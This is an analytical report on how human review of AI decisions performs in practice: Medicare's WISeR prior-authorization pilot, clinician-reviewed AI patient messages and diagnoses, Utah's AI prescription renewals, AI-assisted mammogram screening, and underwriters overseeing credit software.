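A refusal can double a patient's wait for approval. Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, needed a steroid injection for severe back pain. The contractor refused the request on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first application. The first decision therefore took at least 23 days, and the reversal took another 26.

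In Texas, by contrast, Cohere's chief medical officer said that most approved requests got a response the same day, according to PYMNTS. That statement doesn't show how long refusals took, and those were the requests most likely to have waited for a clinician.

### What held requests up

There is little evidence that the clinicians who review refusals caused the delays. The CMS letters that Hanson quotes concern backlogs, missing letters, a late portal and questionable patterns of denials, but not a shortage of clinicians. Zyter, the Arizona contractor, told CMS that its problems were technical and "did not affect the clinical review process." Innovaccer expanded and trained its group of peer reviewers during the first half of the year, so it may have started with too few. The contractors' accounts don't include the review time per request or the number of reviewers, so it is impossible to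 calculate how much delay human review caused.

The best evidence that requests could wait a long time for other reasons comes from Ohio. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software lacked some functions and hadn't been fully tested. CMS had decided not to postpone the launch, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the system was ready. Under the payment rules, it would have earned nothing from those approvals.

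Even so, Ohio doctors complained of long waits. In feedback from March, one described cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Innovaccer's portal was supposed to open on January 5. CMS extended the deadline to February 5, and on February 20 it complained that Innovaccer had missed that date too. It isn't clear how long Innovaccer kept approving everything, and its August presentation describes both approvals and refusals during the first phase. But if it followed the plan at all, some of those requests waited even though no clinician had to review them.

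Problems with decision letters and tracking numbers caused delays that a turnaround figure ending at the decision would not include. For weeks, Zyter sent no letters. In Washington, CMS told the contractor, Virtix Health, that doctors had complained about blank or incomplete letters. Some Arizona doctors got an approval but then had their claims denied because Medicare didn't assign the tracking number until days later, PYMNTS reports. In Texas, the contractor may dismiss a request after deciding it but before a tracking number exists, according to Cohere Health's *When can I begin submitting Medicare authorizations for WISeR patients?*.

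Virtix's portal showed updates on a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so when that person was away, colleagues couldn't find out whether the patient could have the procedure.

Missing records also kept cases open. In August, Innovaccer was waiting for medical records on about 15% of its cases. It had received 45,000 cases since May, so about 6,750 were waiting if the percentage applies to all of them. More clinicians wouldn't have helped with those cases. Innovaccer had stopped accepting medical records by post, partly because it couldn't keep track of them.

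Innovaccer received substantially more cases and calls than it had projected. Its staff received 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails each weekday, and 70% were from people checking the status of a request, so delays created more work.

Even without these problems, the pilot would have added a wait. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher who had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection. In February, he arrived and learned that he now needed approval. He went home and returned about a month later, and the two round trips took 10 hours. A same-day approval might have saved him the second trip if the clinic had requested it before he left home, but the request would still have been extra work. The Washington hospitals reported adding staff and hours to handle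 approvals.

The contractors mostly blamed the rushed start. Genzeon told CMS that it took "full responsibility" and had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined the pilot about a month after the others and that its workflows met the deadlines as of February 28, the day after CMS wrote to it about the missing letters. Virtix acknowledged procedural problems in the first months but called them a natural part of a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

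CMS says that clinicians oversee all AI decisions and that contractors face corrective action for poor performance. It demanded a corrective plan from one contractor, Innovaccer, and threatened to withhold its payments. The letters show that CMS knew about serious delays within weeks, though Hanson points out that they don't establish whether any patient lost necessary care. CMS could have avoided some of the delays by postponing the launch.

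### How many requests the contractors approved

The Washington Post reported that in Texas, Cohere approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review. Other outlets describe these figures slightly differently. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* places the review after an "initial non-authorization", and PYMNTS gives 62% as the approval rate on the first submission.

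If both percentages cover the same 100 requests, Cohere withheld approval from 38 at first and later approved 22 of them, or 58%. These figures don't establish that doctors overruled the AI more than half the time.

What these figures show about human review depends on when the physician's review took place. Cohere's software may have approved 62 requests by itself and sent the other 38 to clinicians, who approved 22 before anyone received a refusal. Human review would then have prevented 22 refusals. But the figures could also refer to the discussion with a clinician that doctors can request when they resubmit. In that case, a clinician had already agreed to all 38 refusals, as the rules require, and Cohere later reversed 22 of them, which would make the first human review look much less reliable.

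West's account is slight evidence that software approved the 62%, since Cohere said it approved most online requests in real time. But clinicians could have approved some of the 62%.

It's also unclear whether the software recommended refusing the 38 requests. It might only have failed to find a document and left the decision to a clinician, who would then have been completing the review rather than correcting an error. If the doctors resubmitted, they may have added records that were missing the first time. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how often clinicians caught the software's mistakes. Cohere could clarify this by reporting how many requests its software approved alone, how many its clinicians approved before any refusal, and how many it approved only after a resubmission.

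Ohio's approval rate looks similar, at about 80%, but Innovaccer doesn't state what it is a percentage of. The company also dismissed about 22% of cases, so the 80% can't refer to all of them. If it refers to the cases that Innovaccer actually decided, the 45,000 cases break down roughly like this:

| Outcome by August 11 | Cases |
|---|---|
| Dismissed | 9,900 |
| Waiting for records | 6,750 |
| Approved | 22,700 |
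| Refused | 5,700 |

On these assumptions, only about half of all cases had ended in approval. Some of the dismissals were harmless, because the pilot didn't cover the service and the doctor needed no approval. For others, the doctor would have had to send a new request.

In Washington, Virtix refused more requests than it approved during the first three months, according to a status report dated March 30. Virtix and one other contractor together refused more than 20,000 requests in that time. CMS told Virtix on March 17 that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the program's guidance.

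| State and contractor | Period in 2026 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere | First months | 62% approved at first, 84% after physician review |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | May to August | About 80% approved, probably of decided cases |
| Washington, Virtix | January to March | Fewer than half approved |

The periods differ, and the requests might too, since some of Medicare's coverage rules vary by region. But the gap between Washington and Texas is so large that the contractors' own practices probably contributed to it. CMS required a clinician to review every refusal in both states, but this didn't make their results consistent.

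All three contractors approved a smaller share of requests than Medicare Advantage insurers, which fully or partly approved more than 92% in 2024. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS unit behind the pilot, told The Washington Post that he expected some difference, particularly at the start. CMS chose these services because it suspected overuse, so the lower approval rates could mean that the pilot is working. They could equally mean that contractors refused valid requests. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent recheck of a sample of decisions.

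### Fewer treatments in the pilot states

The pilot also reduced how often patients received the targeted treatments. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash, Michael Barnett and colleagues that compared health records from the six pilot states with records from the rest of the country. During the first six months, patients in the pilot states received spinal steroid injections 15% less often than expected. Use of the other targeted services fell by nearly 20%.

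Levin-Scherz (2026) notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* that services the pilot didn't target showed no significant change, which makes the pilot a likely cause of the drop. Levin-Scherz also points out that the records include patients who aren't on Medicare. The effect on Medicare patients may therefore have been larger. If Medicare patients made up half of those who would have had injections, and nothing changed for the others, a 15% overall drop would mean a 30% drop among Medicare patients.

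The drop was largest in the first three months, when some of the worst delays occurred, and smaller in the next three. Some patients may have been treated later. Other treatments probably never reached a reviewer because the doctor decided not to request approval. Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system.

The pilot can reduce waste without refusing anything if doctors stop making weak requests, and its approval rate will then rise. But the approval rate won't show whether doctors have also stopped making good requests because the paperwork takes too long. Neprash says the study can't yet show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

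### Exempting doctors with high approval rates

CMS plans to exempt doctors and other providers from the review if they submit at least 10 requests during an assessment period and at least 90% are approved. Contractors can lower this threshold but can't raise it. The exemption lasts at least a year, during which the contractor can ask for the records behind no more than 10 claims.

CMS told contractors to prepare for the first exemptions in July 2026. But Innovaccer said in August that exemptions in Ohio would start in early 2027, so doctors there have to keep requesting approval at least six months longer than CMS intended.

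Luck matters when a doctor submits only ten requests. If each request has an 84% chance of approval, the later Texas rate, that doctor has about an even chance of qualifying, while a doctor who submits 100 has only about a 6% chance. The odds also depend on whether approvals after resubmission count. If only first decisions count and each has a 62% chance of approval, a doctor with ten requests has about a 6% chance of qualifying.

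Exemptions should shorten the queue, but they will make approval rates harder to compare over time. Suppose half of a contractor's requests come from doctors with a 95% approval rate and half from doctors with a 73% rate, for an overall rate of 84%. Once the first group is exempt, the overall rate drops to 73% even though the contractor is no stricter.

### The pilot's status in December 2026

WISeR was still running in early December 2026. CMS had delayed including two of the planned services, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the spine, to allow more time to prepare.

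Opponents in Congress tried to end the pilot. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that the notice announcing WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to lawmakers (GAO decision B-337994). The decision let Democrats seek repeal through a procedure that a Senate minority can't block, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 along party lines against taking up the repeal resolution.

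In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on December 11. Hanson reports that opponents could use the next spending bill to try again to block the funding, and that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027.

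The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 unless the law changes, and CMS has said it may add services and regions. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions. According to the document, some of the added services would need decisions "on a more urgent or emergent basis". A delay like those in New Jersey or Washington could be far more dangerous for patients who need these services urgently than it was for someone waiting for a back injection.

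## Clinicians approving AI advice before it reaches the patient

When a clinic holds AI advice until a doctor approves it, patients can get worse while they wait, which is also what made WISeR's delays serious. A patient who goes two days without a blood thinner may have a stroke, whereas an insurer that pays for a ruined floor two days late can add interest to make up for the delay.

As in prior authorization, holding a case for review is sometimes the riskier choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients request refills of a medicine they already take, and software would wrongly renew 10 of the prescriptions. Doctors reviewing all 1,000 would stop 6 of those, but the wait would leave 30 patients without tablets for a couple of days. For an allergy tablet these gaps hardly matter, but for a blood thinner they might do more harm than the 6 bad renewals would have. The wait causes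 no gap for patients who ask a week before they run out.

Treatment is also harder to undo than payment. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim later or try to recover a wrong payment, but nobody can take back an operation or a dose. Checking a sample of cases afterwards therefore protects patients less than it protects an insurer's money.

Doctors can also examine the patient, which most claims reviewers can't. A doctor who doubts the software can phone the patient, order a blood test or feel a sore abdomen, and may find a mistake that the file doesn't show. These checks take time, and a doctor who only reads what the software collected loses this advantage.

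### Drafted replies to patients

Many US health systems let patients message their doctors through a website or app, and some now use AI to draft the answers. The clinician can send the draft, edit it or write a new reply. The patient receives no reply until the clinician sends one.

Clinicians ignore most AI-drafted replies to patients. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and other clinical staff, who used an average of 20% of the drafts. The time they spent reading messages and writing replies didn't change. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues that covered 10,679 replies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages.

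*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes both of these studies among the 23 it summarizes. In another live pilot, staff used 12% of 21,323 drafts. In a fourth study, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% at follow-up, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

A New York study shows why the time savings are so small. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the computer logs of 75 staff and found that they used 19.4% of drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that using a draft saved about 20 seconds per reply. Saving 20 seconds on one reply in five averages 4 seconds per reply, and reading the four unused drafts could easily take longer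 than the 20 seconds saved. The software also drafted replies to every incoming message, although 80% never got a reply.

Editing also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that found that errors and unnecessary details in the drafts can leave doctors with more to correct.

Clinicians often like the drafts even when they don't save time. In the study by Garcia and colleagues, staff saved no time, but their scores for task load and work exhaustion fell significantly. Editing a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of drafted replies, also found that time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, from 2023. A current model's drafts would probably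 need less correction, but someone would still have to read them.

The evidence on errors comes from simulation. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. This catch rate of 25% to 35% is low even compared with the other experiments where professionals reviewed wrong AI advice.

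Some errors in real drafts could be dangerous. In a test with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, which Hu and colleagues also summarize, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death if sent unedited. Low use of drafts may protect patients, since a doctor who ignores a draft can't send its mistakes. A hospital that counts a rising share of drafts being used as success should therefore also check whether more errors are reaching patients.

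### AI that interviews the patient

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient by text chat, then proposes a diagnosis and a plan. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which a clinician had to approve the AI's advice before it reached the patient.

This version, guardrailed AMIE, may not give the patient individual medical advice during the interview. A separate AI agent checks each message for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a clinical note and a draft message explaining the diagnosis and next steps. A primary care doctor reads these and the full transcript, edits the note and message, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

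In the simulated study, actors played patients in 60 written scenarios, repeating each one with AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers also had to avoid giving advice. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the notes without knowing who or what had done the interview. Independent doctors graded the results, and an AI grader compared the diagnoses with the known answers.

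| Interviewer | Message approved, with or without edits | Leading diagnosis correct | Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 93.3% | 81.7% | 4 of 60 cases |
| Nurse practitioner or physician assistant | 93.3% | 63.3% | 10 of 60 cases |
| Early-career doctor | 80.0% | 53.3% | 12 of 60 cases |

The reviewing doctors improved AMIE's diagnosis in 4 cases and made it worse in 13. This fits the earlier finding that reviewers tend to add errors when the software is more accurate than they are. The doctors' edits to the human interviewers' notes generally helped. The graders judged that the doctors had failed to edit AMIE's patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

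Vedadi and colleagues give several reasons why the doctors' review may still have been useful. Very good notes have more room to get worse than to get better, so some of the decline could be statistical. The doctors had no training in this kind of review, and the graders may have disagreed with them about what a good note contains. The doctors also consistently corrected facts that AMIE had made up, and the diagnosis grades don't fully reflect those corrections.

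In interviews, some reviewers complained that they could request a follow-up consultation but couldn't send the patient a quick question before deciding. This removed much of the advantage a doctor has over a claims reviewer. An "ask the patient" button might have led to better decisions.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 40% less of the doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving would be smaller in practice, falling to about 33% if all of the 6.7% of patients whose message the doctor withheld needed a full consultation afterwards. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, and most doctors don't normally see patients by text chat. Reviewing AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the human interviewers' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more.

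These times cover the doctor's review but not the wait before it. Reviewers often added advice to seek more urgent care, which suggests the wait could matter a great deal. The ban on individual advice includes referrals, so a patient who should go to hospital might not find out until a doctor opens the file. A clinic would need the software to recognize emergencies and alert someone at once.

Vedadi and colleagues describe other companies that use related arrangements with real patients. K Health's chatbot interviews the patient and suggests possible diagnoses and treatments. A clinician then reviews the transcript and deals with the patient directly, so the clinician can ask about anything that looks wrong. At the telehealth platform Alan, a general practitioner must rate every reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over. Alan excludes high-risk conversations.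 Reviewing replies this quickly keeps delays short but requires enough doctors on duty whenever patients are chatting. With AMIE, doctors can review cases when they have time, which makes staffing easier but the patient's wait less predictable.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving them first. Its pilot with the company Doctronic began in January 2026 under a state programme that temporarily waives rules for companies testing AI. The software can renew about 190 common medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new prescription, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

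Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the treatment is working. If the case is complicated or the information conflicts, the software passes the patient to a doctor. Patients can also ask for a doctor at any point.

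Doctors' review of the software's decisions loosens in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | The next 1,000 | After the pharmacy receives it, in every case |
| Three | Everyone after that | Afterwards, in 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Only phase one requires doctors to approve renewals before they take effect. Published accounts of the reviews differ. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement lists nine classes, so this could mean 2,250 reviews. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to check all of them.

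The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, and Fierce Healthcare reports results for the first five. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The software passed the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

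Out of every 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| Neither doctor would have renewed without more information | 22 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with the caution | 193 |
| Software passed the case to a doctor, who thought it too cautious | 87 |

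The software was therefore too cautious about four times as often as it recommended a renewal that neither doctor would approve. The first doctors may also have been too cautious, since a second doctor would have renewed about two thirds of the prescriptions they questioned. Each of these disagreements could delay a medicine the patient needs.

The 97% agreement rate, however, overstates the software's performance. A second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so this step could raise the rate but not lower it. Nobody rechecked renewals the first doctor had wrongly approved. The doctors also work for Doctronic and relied on information its software had gathered, so both the doctor and the software could miss a problem if a patient forgot to mention a new symptom. The state has started an independent review.

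Phase one is also too small to rule out rare but serious mistakes. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. After about three months, the state knew of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the risk from disagreements between doctors and the software as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate.

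In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That answer is reasonable for phase one, but it doesn't address what happens once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance. It also fits Ben Green's worry that a human reviewer makes people accept software they would otherwise reject.

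The agreement also weakens the reviewer's accountability. The state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients who are harmed can still sue.

Reviewing renewals after the pharmacy receives them may be safer than it sounds, because the patient has usually taken the medicine before. Many wrong renewals would also do harm over weeks rather than hours, so a doctor who reads the case the next day could still prevent most of it. A dangerous interaction with a new medicine is an exception. Pharmacists will also know that AI issued the renewal and can send it back to a doctor, so a person can still stop it before the patient gets the medicine. But a pharmacist who sees only the prescription has less information than a doctor who can read the whole interview.

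Phase three will give individual patients less protection, since doctors will look at no more than about one renewal in ten.

Utah extended the approach in October 2026 by approving three more pilots. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne software, from Nolla Health, also goes through three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). All three pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). A first prescription is a harder test than a renewal because no doctor has yet decided that the medicine suits the patient, and the patient may never have taken it.

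### Mammograms and the second radiologist

Many breast screening programmes require two radiologists to read every mammogram independently. These radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Sweden, the MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need a second radiologist.

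The software gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also use the software's findings while reading. The trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

People decided every case before the MASAI trial and still do, so the trial didn't add an approval gate. Most cases now have one reader instead of two. The rule for assigning readers resembles confidence routing, except that a low-risk score removes only the second reader.

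According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the arrangement cut the reading workload by 44% without significantly increasing false positives, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Standard reading takes 2,000 readings for 1,000 women. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, so about 120 women would get a second reader, assuming the figure counts only readings.

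An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women was less conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group. The trial's design supports the conclusion that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, but the reduction could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, rose by a statistically significant 6.7 percentage points.

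A single reader could still miss a cancer that the software scored too low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of the software on past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rule, the other 12.9% would have had only one reader. The newer version reduced that share to 6.5%, but it did no better on interval cancers, giving fewer than half of them a score of 10.

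Other programmes have used AI to add a check. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the software acted as a third reader. If its score passed a threshold, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. This worked better than two radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. This approach keeps the readers independent, much as Berger and colleagues recommend, but radiologists still have to do both of the first two readings.

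An insurer can't copy MASAI's rule directly if only one person reviews each claim, because removing a reviewer from low-risk claims would leave none. The rule would fit a process like Cigna's usual one, where a nurse and then a doctor handled a denial. The insurer could have one of them review every case and add the other for the cases most likely to be wrong, as long as the person reviewing alone had the qualifications the law requires.

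### How the four arrangements compare

| Use | What the AI does | Who approves | Time saved or added | Errors caught or missed | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Drafts a reply | The clinician who sends it | None in one pilot, extra reading in another, 20 seconds saved per used draft in New York | 13 to 15 of 20 doctors missed each planted error | Times from care, errors from simulation |
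| Guardrailed AMIE | Interviews the patient, proposes a diagnosis and plan | A primary care doctor | About 40% less doctor time than a full consultation in an earlier study | Edits improved 4 diagnoses and worsened 13, out of 60 | Simulation |
| Utah renewals | Questions the patient, recommends renewal or refers to a doctor | A doctor, in phase one | No figures | Doctors questioned 9% of recommended renewals | Care |
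| MASAI | Scores the mammogram, supports the reading | One radiologist, or two for the highest score | 44% less reading | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, against 5.0 | Care |

All the time savings are relative to clinicians doing the work themselves. AI saved the most time where it replaced a whole task, such as the patient interview or the second reading. It saved little on messages, because the clinician still had to read the patient's question, check the draft and usually rewrite it.

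Errors can also be measured much better in screening than in the other uses, because a missed cancer often becomes apparent within a couple of years, whatever the radiologist concluded. In Utah, the main measure is whether doctors agreed with the software. Following patients' health after renewal would be a better test, but serious harm from a routine renewal is probably so rare that the test would need many thousands of patients.

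None of the four measured how much longer patients waited because a doctor had to approve the AI's advice. Utah could measure this delay if its pilot reaches phase two, by comparing how long renewals took to reach the pharmacy before and after the advance review ended. The agreement doesn't list this time as a performance measure until phase three, but it requires Doctronic's software to log every decision, so the company may already have the times for phase one.

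## Human approval in lending and fraud checks

Banks use human approval for both lending decisions and fraud checks, but fraud checks tolerate much less delay. A loan applicant can usually wait a few hours, while a customer whose payment the bank has stopped may be standing at a shop counter or trying to complete a house purchase. However, if the bank releases a fraudulent payment to end the wait, it may never get the money back.

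In lending, software estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, then recommends whether to lend and on what terms. An underwriter, the employee responsible for the decision, approves the loan, declines it or changes the terms. The bank lends nothing until the underwriter decides, so the main risk of a delay is that the applicant borrows elsewhere.

In a fraud check, software scores every payment, lets most of them through and holds the suspicious ones until an analyst releases or blocks them. If one analyst averages five minutes per review and nine held payments arrive each hour, the one-reviewer formula gives an average of 20 minutes from arrival to decision. That is fast for a loan application but too slow for a shopper waiting to complete a purchase.

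Most customers whose payments are held are honest, because fraud is rare. Suppose 170 of 100,000 card payments are fraudulent, about the rate in the card data that Singh and colleagues used. Software that flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the honest payments would hold 136 frauds and 499 honest payments. Analysts should release nearly four in five of these 635 payments, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 53 hours.

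An insurer that holds a claim on suspicion of fraud is in a position more like a lender's than that of a bank checking a payment while the customer waits at the till. It has less reason to hurry than the bank because it keeps the money while it investigates, and any harm from the delay falls on the claimant.

### Software against underwriters on car loans

Lenders have scored borrowers by computer for decades. In *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) estimated that automated credit scoring raised a car lender's profit by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half the benefit came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer ones more generous loans.

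The best comparison of underwriters with full automation also comes from car loans. A large US lender introduced an automated system in 2013 and randomly sent half of its applications to it and half to underwriters. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the automated loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) reported in an earlier presentation that about 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans. Automated loans were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, which implies a default rate of about 22%, compared with 23.5% for the underwriters' loans. Their interest rates were also 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit came from borrowers paying more.

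Underwriters did about as well as the software on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complex ones. Incentives explain part of the gap. The lender placed restrictions on loans to risky borrowers that exceeded 125% of the car's value. Underwriters competed with other lenders for each loan, and they could offer a risky borrower a low rate if the loan stayed just under that limit. Among loans just under the limit, the automated ones had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years than the underwriters' loans.

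The presentation cites some research in which automation shortened the processing of mortgage applications, and other research in which it didn't always make financial institutions faster.

The software and the underwriters decided separately, so neither half of the experiment had an approval step. The comparison also covers only loans that the lender made, so it doesn't show which side turned away more people who would have repaid. Still, an underwriter approving this software's decisions would be checking decisions more accurate than the average underwriter's. To improve on them, the underwriter would probably need information the software didn't have.

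*When Models Fail*, a working paper on car loans, finds large differences in how much lenders automate, both between companies and within them. It tries to explain these differences by how well automated underwriting performed during the COVID-19 pandemic, when past data became a less reliable guide.

### What lenders know that the software doesn't

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested what happens when people can more easily change software's recommendations. The 428 lenders in their experiment were suppliers offering trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. The company Credit2B gave them a score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. In late 2018, a randomly chosen half also got a slider for raising or lowering that limit to reflect their private information.

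Lenders with the slider moved further from the recommendations. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, their customers' payment records and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

The improvement in credit risk came only from customers with little public information, namely private companies with no published accounts and no social media presence. The extra discretion made no detectable difference for other customers.

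Some of the private information was personal. One lender had recorded that a customer assured the lender it would eventually pay because the lender had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms" from the start. Lenders were more likely to write comments about customers whose credit differed most from the recommendation.

When several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider led to worse credit risk but higher sales. A supplier might accept that trade-off, but anyone who judged its staff only on late payments would count it as a mistake.

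The experiment was short and didn't compare human approval with full automation. Lenders could already depart from the recommendations, and did so by 62% on average, so the slider only made this easier. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

### A lender that brought people back

At a Chinese small-business lender, loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and software made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, software has made a recommendation and an officer has decided. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analyzed 18,490 loans that the officers approved in 2024.

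The lender brought officers back to approve more loans. Regulators had capped interest rates, which limited what the lender could charge risky borrowers, and the software was refusing so many applicants that the business struggled to grow.

The software uses more than 20,000 variables to write a report that recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. An officer then makes the decision after an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, which usually takes about 30 minutes. Human approval adds at least half an hour to a typical application compared with full automation. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, so the meetings for those loans alone took about 400 hours.

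Officers often overrode the software, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. They also lent more (an average of 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947) and charged less interest (14.5% instead of 18.2%).

Chen and colleagues estimate that these loans earned an average of 13,153 yuan, compared with 13,377 on the software's terms. The officers did better than the software on 52% of the loans, but some of their worst decisions were very costly. Based on these figures, the meetings do not seem to have been worth the time.

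But this comparison is probably unfair to the officers. When Chen and colleagues calculated the software's profit, they included loans it had recommended refusing, as if the lender had made them on the terms the software proposed. If the software had decided alone, it would have refused those loans and earned nothing from them. It would have made only 39 of every 100 loans in the study, and those would have had to earn an average of about 34,000 yuan each to match the officers' total. The calculation also assumes that borrowers would have accepted the higher rates and repaid just as reliably.

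The study may also overstate the officers' contribution. The profits leave out their pay, and the lender might have found other borrowers for the money. The study excludes any loans that the software recommended and the officers refused, some of which might have been profitable.

The officers' results varied with the circumstances. The table gives Chen and colleagues' estimates, converted into percentage points of the amount lent. The estimates are correlations, so the circumstances may not have caused the differences.

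| Circumstance | Officer's profit compared with the software's terms |
|---|---|
| The officer used information such as a relative's offer to help repay | 0.2 to 0.9 points better |
| The officer had personal ties to people involved, or pressure to approve more loans | 0.6 to 1.1 points worse |
| The borrower had other loans, or the officer didn't know the industry | 0.7 to 1.4 points worse |
| The officer decided at a busy time or just before dinner | 0.2 to 0.4 points worse |

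In July 2024, the lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated officers. After that, private information helped more and most conflicts of interest did less damage. But complexity and fatigue did more damage, perhaps because officers were trying to think harder about each loan.

These results help explain why underwriters did worse than the software on complex car loans in one experiment, while suppliers improved on it for obscure customers in the other. A complex application may contain plenty of data that is hard to weigh, and software tends to weigh it better than people do. There is little data on an obscure company, and someone who knows the owner can add to it.

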